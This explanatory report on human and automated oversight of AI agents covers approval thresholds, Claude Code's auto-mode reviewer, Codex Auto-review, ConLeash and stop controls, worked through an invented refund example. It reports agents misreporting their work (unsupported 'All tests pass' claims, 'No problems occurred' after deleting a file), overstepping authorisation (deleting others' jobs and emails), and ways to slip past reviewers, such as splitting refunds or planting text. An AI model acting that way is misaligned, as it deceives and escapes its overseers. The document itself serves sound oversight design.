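An agent's fluent explanation of its action may be incomplete, which is a reason not to put it at the top of the prompt. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in thousands of real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims.

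The low figure isn't a fault in itself, because a summary is meant to leave things out. A more serious problem is that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. A reader would therefore learn least about the departures that most needed checking.

Some reports also stated results that nothing in the log could have produced. One read "All tests pass", but the agent had searched the test files without running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no support in the log for 63 of them. The 99 came from the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the unsupported share of all claims could be very different.

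Agents' accounts are no better after an accident. In the file-damage reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues report that one agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

This can happen even when the agent isn't being deceptive. If it misread the customer's email, it will probably repeat the misreading in its explanation. "The customer reports that the kettles arrived damaged, so a full refund is due" sounds sensible to a clerk who hasn't seen the email.

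Anthropic keeps such explanations away from the automated reviewer in Claude Code. The reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results that tools return. The agent's prose might otherwise lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for instance by stating that the user had already approved the action. Tool results are risky because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

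Anthropic's automated reviewer did worse on a set of real cases of overreach when the record it was shown included the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic says this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. But the set had only 52 cases, and Anthropic doesn't report how large the drop was. It also describes adding both together, so it isn't clear which of them caused the drop.

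The removal also hides where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the automated reviewer can't check whether the agent found it in a search result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because the removal protects against planted instructions. It also tried removing the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This is a good reason to keep the original request in any prompt.

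All of this concerns a language model, and people may respond differently. Magentic-UI's users often trusted a wrong answer because the process behind it looked reasonable, so people probably share some of the weakness. But no experiment seems to have removed an agent's explanation from a human reviewer's prompt and counted the errors caught. People also need some of what Anthropic removes, such as the delivery record, which is a tool result.

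For a human reviewer, separating the two kinds of text is probably better than removing both. The retailer could copy the delivery record straight from its own database and put the agent's explanation last, with a label. The explanation may be useful there, because a clerk who has just read that one kettle was cracked can spot the mistake on reaching the agent's sentence about damaged kettles.

### What developers rely on in practice

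People who oversee agents every day have already found ways to read less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identifies four forms of oversight work. The developers set limits and standing instructions before a task (a priori control), worked out a plan with the agent (co-planning), watched it run (real-time monitoring) and checked the result (post hoc review). They rarely watched the agent live and talked most about checking the result. Checking was hard because they hadn't written the code, and they felt they had to reread all of it each time the agent fixed something.

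They coped by taking shortcuts, and the evidence on some of these is discouraging.

A plan is poor evidence of what an agent actually did, but several developers studied the plan closely and paid little attention to what the agent did afterwards. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to have to correct the work later when an agent departed from its plan, so these departures are often harmless.

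**Passing tests do not prove that code is correct.** One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This would be true if the tests covered every requirement, but that is difficult to ensure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the silent defects all passed the automatic checks, and participants left most of them in place. Success rates ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest, so a reviewer who does well on one kind of error may miss nearly all of another.

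Developers skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd. This can catch a missing file, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong number in the expected place.

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to trust an agent's work in areas they don't know well. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding they "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but two agents can easily make the same mistake if the instructions were ambiguous.

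Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. The shortcuts are often reasonable. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes built only for a demonstration, where mistakes do little harm. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. The four forms of oversight partly reflect the researchers' questions about what developers did before, during and after a run.

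Since people will take these shortcuts anyway, software could make them safer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that no logged action verifies, and showing which planned steps the agent skipped and which actions it took that weren't in the plan. They haven't tested whether reviewers would catch more errors this way, but reviewers would have little to read. A manager at the retailer who had approved refunds for the 60 customers on the lost lorry would see at once if the agent had refunded a sixty-first.

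## Which actions should wait for a person's decision?

A prompt that gives a reviewer all the information they need takes time to read, so a company can't hold every action for review. To decide which actions to hold, it can consider how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects outsiders, whether it is new, and whether the user authorised it.

### The five criteria

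The size of a possible harm should be judged together with how easily it can be reversed, because even a large effect does little damage if someone can restore the earlier state in seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to allow an action that only reads something, and 69% were less willing to allow a deletion. The interviewees also cared about recovery, and one relied on backups to make an agent's mistakes repairable. A rule that holds every deletion for a person's decision would therefore delay some that are easily undone, and it would miss irreversible changes that delete nothing.

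Actions that reach other people are harder to take back, and those people had no say in them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at a healthcare company who lets Claude Code work without prompts but has set it not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at another company goes back to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they illustrate the practice but don't show how common it is.

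Novelty matters because an agent's good record on familiar actions is weak evidence about how it will handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that lets the company's own agents reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. But a familiar destination is a weak guarantee of safety, because an agent that safely sent a public report to a website yesterday might send it a customer list today.

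The last criterion, authorisation, is different from technical permission, because an agent can exceed its authorisation without having to bypass a technical barrier. In a case from Anthropic's internal records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too.

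Authorisation can't settle the matter alone, because people also authorise mistakes. A manager who types the wrong order number has authorised the wrong refund.

### Plan, action or finished work

A company also has to choose the stage when a person reviews the agent's work. The table shows which errors a careful reviewer could still stop at each stage.

| Error | Review of the plan | Review of each action | Review of the finished work |
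|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | Yes | Sometimes | Only if someone can undo the work |
| Wrong amount or recipient | Only if the plan states it | Yes | No, once the money or message has gone |
| The agent departs from an approved plan | No | Yes, one call at a time | Only if someone can undo the effects |
| Harmless-looking steps combine to leak data | Sometimes | Only if the prompt shows the earlier steps | No |
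| The agent left something out | Yes, if the plan leaves it out | No | Yes, if there is still time to add it |

At the invented retailer, the agent has to refund 60 customers whose parcels were on a lost lorry. A manager who reviews the plan can notice that the agent has picked the wrong lorry. A clerk who reviews each proposed refund can stop one that is twice the right amount. Neither is likely to notice a customer the agent forgot, but someone who checks the finished list can, and that customer can still get a refund.

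In software development, reviewing finished work can also miss harmful actions. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can read a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. Even a developer who checks every line of that code would miss these actions.

People review agents' work at more than one stage. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end, and 31% review changes step by step. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. Intermediate checks can catch an early error before it spoils the later work.

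Reversibility is also a good guide to when a person should review an action. A reviewer can check unreleased code at the end of the task, but needs to check a payment before it is sent. A plan review is worth adding when one misunderstanding would affect many actions, as in the lorry example.

### A threshold for holding an action

For actions whose harm has a price, a company can calculate which ones to hold. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, *u* the share of that harm that nobody can recover, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *R* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *H* × *u*. With review, the company still loses the share that the reviewer misses, (1 − *c*) × *p* × *H* × *u*, and it pays *R*. Review is therefore worth its cost if

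*p* × *H* × *u* × *c* > *R*

At the retailer, 2% of proposed refunds are wrong. Suppose a review costs $2 and clerks catch 60% of wrong refunds, about the rate in Yan's experiment when people decided on every action. For simplicity, this example counts the whole refund as the harm. If the retailer can't recover any of the money, it should hold refunds above about $167 (2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60)). The other rows change one input at a time.

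| Refunds that are wrong | Share nobody can recover | Catch rate | Hold refunds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 60% | $167 |
| 2% | 50% | 60% | $333 |
| 2% | 100% | 13.6% | $735 |
| 10% | 100% | 60% | $33 |

In the third row, worse reviewers lead to fewer held refunds. A $500 refund is no safer when the clerks are careless, but their review isn't worth the $2 it costs. The retailer would do better to improve the prompt or cap what the agent may pay. One threshold for all refunds is also crude. If refunds without a delivery record are wrong 10% of the time, as in the last row, the retailer should hold those of $33 or more.

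The rule leaves out wrongful refusals and delay. Let *f* be the share of good refunds that clerks refuse, *W* the cost of each such refusal and *D* the cost of making one customer wait. The condition becomes

*p* × *H* × *u* × *c* > *R* + *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

The threshold rises from $167 to about $257 if clerks refuse 3% of valid refunds, each wrongful refusal costs $20 in complaints and lost business, and each delay costs 50 cents.

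Other omissions are harder to put into a formula. The catch rate probably depends on the threshold, since a lower threshold sends clerks more refunds and tired clerks catch fewer errors. A customer could split a $500 claim into four of $125 to avoid review, so the retailer has to add up refunds per customer. An agent that misreads the returns policy will repeat the mistake, so the total loss will be larger than the first wrong refund. And a company that counts only its own losses will give too little weight to harm to outsiders, such as a message that reveals a customer's address to a stranger.

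The rule is least useful for rare disasters. Suppose the agent could delete the retailer's order database, at a cost of $1 million. With the same catch rate and review cost, holding the deletion for review saves money on average if more than one in 300,000 such deletions would be a mistake. Nobody can estimate a probability that small from experience. Even 1,000 deletions without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of about 0.3%, a thousand times higher. It makes more sense to hold every such action or prevent the agent from performing it.

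### Tiers of oversight

Most companies will sort actions into a few tiers instead of calculating a threshold for each. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for people who build agents, proposes three. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The retailer might let the agent look up orders, notify a manager of each refund up to $167 and hold larger ones for approval. The middle tier puts a person on the loop, so it protects only against effects the manager can still stop or reverse after reading the notification.

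Amazon's guidance is not entirely consistent about which actions belong in the lowest tier. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a stricter baseline, where only read-only actions run without approval and even low-risk changes need one reviewer to approve them. The two versions would produce very different numbers of approval prompts for a coding agent that edits hundreds of files.

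In the same guidance, AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision about an action's tier if the model is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. An attacker could plant text that causes the model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. Such text can't change fixed rules, so AWS recommends using them to set the tier, with a model's assessment as an optional input.

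Singapore's regulator, IMDA, names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. These cover most of the five criteria, though effects on outsiders count only if they make an action high-stakes or irreversible. An international meeting on AI safety that Singapore hosted in May 2026 led to guidance on how the tiers should change over time, with a company relaxing its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

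Before a company lets an agent act without approval, it needs to know how many of the agent's past actions were actually wrong. A long run of approvals doesn't show this, because people approve nearly everything. The agent's record with one language model may not hold after an update to the next.

### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode shows what a working set of tiers looks like. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, each tool call goes through up to four steps:

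1. **Allowed tools.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow standing rule. The software ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because a script can do almost anything.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without review, since the user can inspect the changes later with version control, software that records each version of the code.
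3. **A quick filter.** A language model looks at every other action and answers only yes or no to whether to block it. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. **A second look.** If the filter flags an action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

The model checks an action against more than 20 block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. The rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass review and affect other people's work. They apply to an action's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to judge what the script does. The model treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

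The first two steps are fixed rules of the kind AWS recommends, and they handle routine work without the model, which is slower and less predictable. The last two reduce one kind of error but increase another, as Anthropic's tests show.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
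| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it lets through more than twice as much overreach as the filter alone. A company could instead ask a person to decide on every action that the filter flags and the second look clears. That person would get roughly 800 prompts per 10,000 calls in order to find about a tenth of the overreach. Nearly all the prompts would be for harmless actions, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end.

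The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but treated partial consent as full consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the model took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

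The model seems fairly good at judging whether an action is dangerous but worse at judging whether the user intended it, which the user knows best. When an action is clearly dangerous and the user's consent is vague, a short question to the user is likely to be worth the interruption.

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Since March, the reviewer has also started blocking the agent from sending code or secrets to outside destinations, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The reviewer also now gets information about what would be lost before a command that could discard unsaved work.

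Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed. These tests covered deliberate attacks, and Anthropic's August article gives no new miss rate for the ordinary overreach in the 52 cases, so it isn't clear how much of the problem with partial consent remains.

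Although auto mode outperformed paid testers, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer Vorwerck interviewed, who said "you're still responsible for what happens," checks every tool call by hand when the agent works on such systems.

### OpenAI's approach

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with network access off and in a sandbox, an isolated area in which the operating system limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current project. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) reports that this design was still in use in November 2026 and that the user controls the limits on files and network access.

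With a setting called Auto-review, a second agent answers these approval requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person would therefore have answered three requests instead of 720.

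| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, narrowly allowed commands | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the automated reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the tools' results |
| Overreach caught | 83% of 52 real actions | 90.3% of artificial cases |

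The catch rates don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. The reviewers also differ in what they see. Anthropic removes the agent's own words so that they can't sway the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer sees those words but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts itself. OpenAI's reviewer could in principle check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's can't, but it also reads more text that an attacker might have written. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same cases.

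A sandbox works well when most of the possible harm would happen outside it. It doesn't prevent a wrong edit inside, and it would hardly help the retailer, since every refund sends money out of the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They warn that the reviewer can't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make its request look harmless or cause damage inside the sandbox. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines the sandbox and Auto-review with further controls, including monitoring.

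### How far one approval should reach

Every approval has a scope. A clerk who approves a refund could be approving only that payment, all similar refunds until the end of the shift, or any refund that fits a rule such as "refunds up to $50 when the warehouse has scanned the return". A wider scope means fewer approval requests, but the clerk then has to judge actions the agent hasn't proposed yet.

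A user's approval can cover anything from a single action to a whole program. In Codex, if the automated reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, though according to OpenAI the reviewer may still refuse it. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules covered an entire scripting language.

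AWS advises companies to limit each lasting approval to a specific command, type of input or resource, record it and make it revocable. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for lasting approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS rules out approving every future action of a given type, since this removes human oversight from all of them.

ConLeash, the system for narrower permissions that *Options, Not Clicks* tested, classifies each tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. An approval covers a later call only if that call is no broader than the approved one on any of these four dimensions and stays within any limit the user chose, such as a particular folder. If a user lets an agent search the sales folder, the agent can search it again without asking, but a search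 of the user's whole home folder brings up a new prompt. Users can also write rules in ordinary language that no later approval can override, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients".

The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of those calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and an "Always Allow" button caught none.

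The comparison makes auto mode look worse than it should, because auto mode checks for dangerous actions rather than unapproved ones, and going beyond an earlier approval isn't necessarily harmful. But an action can be both unapproved and dangerous. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

ConLeash also has drawbacks. Catching 278 crossings in 50 sessions means between five and six prompts per session, and the study doesn't show that people would answer them well. The reported delay of 8.2 milliseconds per call leaves out the 4.7 seconds a language model takes to classify the call, which the researchers hope to reduce by doing the classification in advance. The system also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", or distinguish colleagues' email addresses from outsiders'.

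In the ConLeash trial with 16 people, earlier approvals covered 41.9% of tool calls, so participants didn't have to answer prompts for those. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 absolute limits that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen of the 16 preferred it to ordinary prompts. Demand for this kind of control seems to extend beyond the trial, since 56% of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted finer control over what agents may do or access.

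*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users choose whether to refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. An agent told "you may not open my password file" is still free to look for the password elsewhere. A broader refusal, such as "do nothing that needs my password", rules that out.

### More held actions or fewer

One argument for requiring a person's decision on more actions is that automated reviewers make the same mistakes everywhere. If a certain phrasing gets a dangerous command past the software, it can work against every customer using that software, whereas an attacker can't count on every person missing the same thing. People also know what they meant by a vague request. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, and a company might respect that preference even if it is less efficient.

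The argument for asking people to approve fewer actions is that they stop paying attention when asked too often. Trębacz and colleagues contend that frequent prompts make people less safe, because users respond by turning off the sandbox, allowing whole programs or approving commands they don't understand. Interruptions also take time. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Both claims come from companies whose products are more attractive with fewer prompts, but other sources also provide evidence that people approve commands without reading them.

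For the retailer, the choice of which refunds to review can determine whether the reviews save more than they cost. Suppose 80 of its 1,000 daily refunds average $300 and the other 920 average $40, with 2% wrong in both groups. If clerks review only the 80 large refunds and catch 60% of the errors, they save about $288 a day, and the reviews cost $160. If they review all 1,000 and their catch rate falls to 13.6%, they save about $165, and the reviews cost $2,000. Even if they still caught 60%, they would save only about $730. This is a strong case for reviewing fewer small payments.

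The case for letting an agent act without waiting for approval is weaker when the harm would be irreversible or fall on outsiders, or when the user's consent is unclear. Anthropic accepts part of this in its own advice on production systems. Sources disagree mainly about actions in between, such as low-risk changes to shared files, on which even Amazon's two pages differ. A company can settle such cases for its own reviewers by holding more actions for a while and measuring what share of planted errors the reviewers catch. If it doubles the number of similar actions it holds and that share falls by more than half, its reviewers will stop fewer errors than before.

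## How does an agent pause, resume and stop?

An agent's action stays on hold only if something outside the language model blocks it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

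The agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes that her larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can still process it. An early instruction can be lost in the process. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

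An instruction is text that the model reads, so it can make some tool calls less likely but can't block them. An enforced limit is code that every call has to pass through, regardless of what is in the model's context. Yan draws the same distinction from this incident. Claude Code's automated reviewer has a similar weakness to an instruction. If a user types "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload code, but it finds that boundary by rereading the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message, and recommends a standing rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

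Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, similarly advises developers to enforce limits in code, because someone can persuade a model to ignore an instruction, but the model can't skip an `if` statement that runs after it has made its call. However, an enforced limit protects only the tools it covers. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, for example, describes enforced approval for commands on the user's computer, so an agent that deleted email through a separate mail service would need another check there.

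### One refund from pause to payment

Suppose the invented retailer holds refunds above $167. At 4:50 pm its agent proposes a $300 refund for a coffee machine, and a clerk answers the next morning. Two toolkits for building agents, LangChain's LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, provide parts of the process. A complete version has seven steps:

1. The software intercepts the call. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer marks the refund tool as needing approval, either always or when a test such as "more than $167" is true. In LangGraph, the developer puts a command called `interrupt` wherever the program should pause, which can be inside the refund tool.
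2. It saves the state of the run, including the pending call. With the state in a database, the server can shut down overnight.
3. It notifies the clerk. Both toolkits pass the request to the retailer's own application, which has to find the right clerk and display the evidence.
4. It records the decision, along with who made it and when.
5. It checks that the action and the relevant facts haven't changed since the clerk saw them.
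6. It pays the refund once.
7. It logs the result next to the approval, so that an auditor can match the payment to the clerk's decision.

The toolkits handle most of the work of pausing and resuming a run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide shows how to turn a paused run into text, store it and reload it later, even in a different process. LangChain stores each run under an identifier, and whoever resumes the run has to supply the same one, because a new identifier starts an empty run. The saved state can contain sensitive data, so OpenAI advises developers not to put secrets in any data they add to it.

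The retailer has to build much of the rest. Holloran points out that the toolkit records the decision but doesn't keep an audit trail of who approved what.

### Between approval and payment

The clerk's approval should apply to one exact action. In OpenAI's toolkit, an ordinary approval covers a single call, which the software recognises by its ID. But an application can let the clerk approve the tool for the rest of the run. A $3,000 refund later in that run would then go out without the software asking the clerk again. This broader approval stays in effect after the software saves and reloads the run. The retailer should probably not offer it for payments.

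OpenClaw ties approval to more details. When it asks for approval to run a command on a connected machine, it stores the exact command, the folder, the agent and the session. If any of these changes before the command runs, OpenClaw rejects it. It also tries to identify the script that the command will run, and blocks the command if that file has changed since the approval. OpenClaw describes this protection as best-effort, because a program can load other files that the check doesn't cover. For a refund, which is simpler, the retailer could store the order number, amount and card with the approval, and check that all three still match just before paying.

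A clerk may want to correct a refund instead of refusing it. LangGraph lets a reviewer edit a proposed action before the run resumes, and the approval should then apply to the edited version. But if the clerk raises the amount, the clerk is now requesting the extra money, so under separation of duties somebody else should approve it.

**The facts can change while the request waits.** Overnight, a colleague answering phones might refund the same customer by hand. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock and policies after a long pause. Holloran adds that the software should recheck the permissions of the approver, who may have changed roles, when it carries out the action. The agent may also have changed. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the paused run so that the matching version of the software can resume it.

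An expiry time on approvals limits how much the facts can change before a refund is paid. If approvals expire after 24 hours, the software has to ask again before it pays a refund approved earlier than that. A colleague could still issue the same refund in the short time between the last check and the payment. The payment system can guard against this by refusing any refund that would bring the total refunded above what the customer paid.

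**Resuming an agent can run the same code twice.** After a pause, LangGraph restarts the whole step, which LangChain calls a node, rather than continuing from the line where it paused. Any code before the pause therefore runs again. Suppose a step sends a customer a $10 voucher and then asks a clerk to approve a refund. When the clerk answers, the customer gets a second voucher. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause, move them to a separate step, or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further.

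OpenAI's toolkit resumes from the point where it stopped, but a payment can still happen twice if the clerk double-clicks, or if the server crashes after paying but before recording the payment. Holloran's remedy is to attach the tool call's ID to the payment and reject any second payment with the same ID. The payment system should do this check, since the crashed server has no record of the payment. If the agent is unsure whether a refund went through and proposes it again, the new call will have a new ID, so the software also has to look for earlier refunds on the same order.

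### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer. OpenClaw refuses by default if it needs approval and can't reach any screen on which to ask, though its owner can change this so that the command runs. An early-2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation also treated a timeout as a refusal. A company has four basic choices:

| Default | What happens to the refund | Main drawback |
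|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent receives a refusal and no money moves | Good refunds fail whenever the clerks are away |
| Wait | The refund stays in the queue | The facts go out of date, and nobody may notice the queue growing |
| Escalate | A deputy or manager gets the request | The deputy may know less about the case, or may also be away |
| Proceed | The retailer pays | An absent clerk has the same effect as a clerk who approves everything |

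Refusing a request isn't always the cheapest choice, even if it seems the safest. For the $300 refund, the earlier invented figures were a 2% chance that the refund is wrong, $20 for each wrongful refusal and 50 cents for a delay. If the retailer pays without review and can't recover a wrong payment, it loses $6 on average. If it refuses, it loses $19.60 on average, because there is a 98% chance that the customer is entitled to the money. Waiting for a clerk costs about $5.50, which covers the $2 review, the delay and the clerk's own mistakes.

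On these numbers, waiting is only slightly better than paying automatically. But the 2% might rise if customers learn that the retailer pays every claim made while the clerks are away. Paying by default also puts the clerk on the loop instead of in it. For an action such as deleting the order database, the retailer should refuse by default, because a mistaken deletion could cost $1 million and a delay would do little harm.

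The retailer can also combine the defaults. A refund might wait until noon, go to a deputy for the afternoon, and lapse after two days with a message to the customer.

### After a refusal

OpenAI's toolkit lets the developer write the message the model receives after a refusal. Holloran recommends giving a short reason, such as that the amount exceeds the order total, so the agent can correct itself or explain the problem to the customer instead of repeating the call. A reason can also help the agent avoid review. If the message is "refunds above $167 need approval", the agent might split a $300 refund into two of $150 to stay below the limit.

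Claude Code's automated reviewer also returns a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule the action broke. Anthropic adds an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. In one case inside the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the reviewer blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full control over the account. Anthropic says that in this case and two others, Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user.

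If the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automatic review resumes once the user approves an action. The limit of 20 covers an agent that alternates between blocked and harmless actions and so never reaches three in a row. Users can't change either limit.

These limits matter because the reviewer sometimes misses harmful actions. If an agent kept proposing them and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, as in Anthropic's March tests, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through before it reached three blocks in a row. With ten attempts and no limit, the chance would be 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, and most agents probably move towards safer actions after a refusal. Still, a reviewer that judges single actions fairly well can be weak against an agent that keeps trying.

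Claude Code can also run without a user present, for example in an overnight job. In March 2026, such a run ended when it reached a limit on blocked actions. Anthropic has since changed this, and according to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few mistaken blocks from ending a long job, but it also means that repeated blocks no longer stop an agent that keeps trying. A company that wants the old behaviour has to count the blocks and end the run itself.

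### Stopping a running agent

Yue noticed that her agent was deleting email, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her messages ordering it to stop. She finally ran to the computer that hosted it.

The agent carried on even though her messages were instructions too. A dependable stop control has to act on something the agent needs, such as the running program, its network connection or its passwords. The retailer could give its clerks a button that cancels the agent's access to the payment system, which would work even if the agent never processed another message. Everyone who might notice a problem needs access to the button, including from home if the agent works at night.

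The harm an agent does before it stops depends on its speed and on three delays: how long people take to notice the problem, how long they take to reach the control, and how long the control takes to work. Suppose the retailer's agent goes wrong and pays a $40 refund every five seconds. If a clerk notices after four minutes and needs another minute to stop it, the agent will have paid 60 refunds, or $2,400. Better training might shorten the four minutes a little. A limit of one refund a minute would cut the loss to about $200 and still allow the usual 1,000 refunds a day if the agent works around the clock.

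Stopping the agent can leave work half done. For example, the agent might be refunding the 60 customers whose parcels were on the lost lorry, with the work divided among three sub-agents (agents it starts to handle parts of a task). A manager presses stop after 25 refunds. If the stop command reaches only the main agent, the sub-agents may keep issuing refunds. The manager also needs a list of the 25 customers, and has to check with the bank about any payment in progress, because a request that has already left the retailer may still go through.

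Pauses are complicated for the same reason. In OpenAI's toolkit, approval requests from sub-agents appear on the main run, so a clerk can find them in one place. But if the clerk answers only some of the requests, those calls can go ahead while the others wait, so a run with a pending request may still be active.

### How often users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users interrupted Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when they still had to approve actions by default. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

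Experienced users also let the agent run without manual approval more often, in more than 40% of sessions by the time they had reached 750 sessions, compared with roughly 20% for users with fewer than 50. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical, and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

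The data fit Anthropic's interpretation but don't show that users who watch an agent catch its harmful actions. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt. After switching to automatic approval, they could interrupt more often even if they pay less attention. The data also don't include how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

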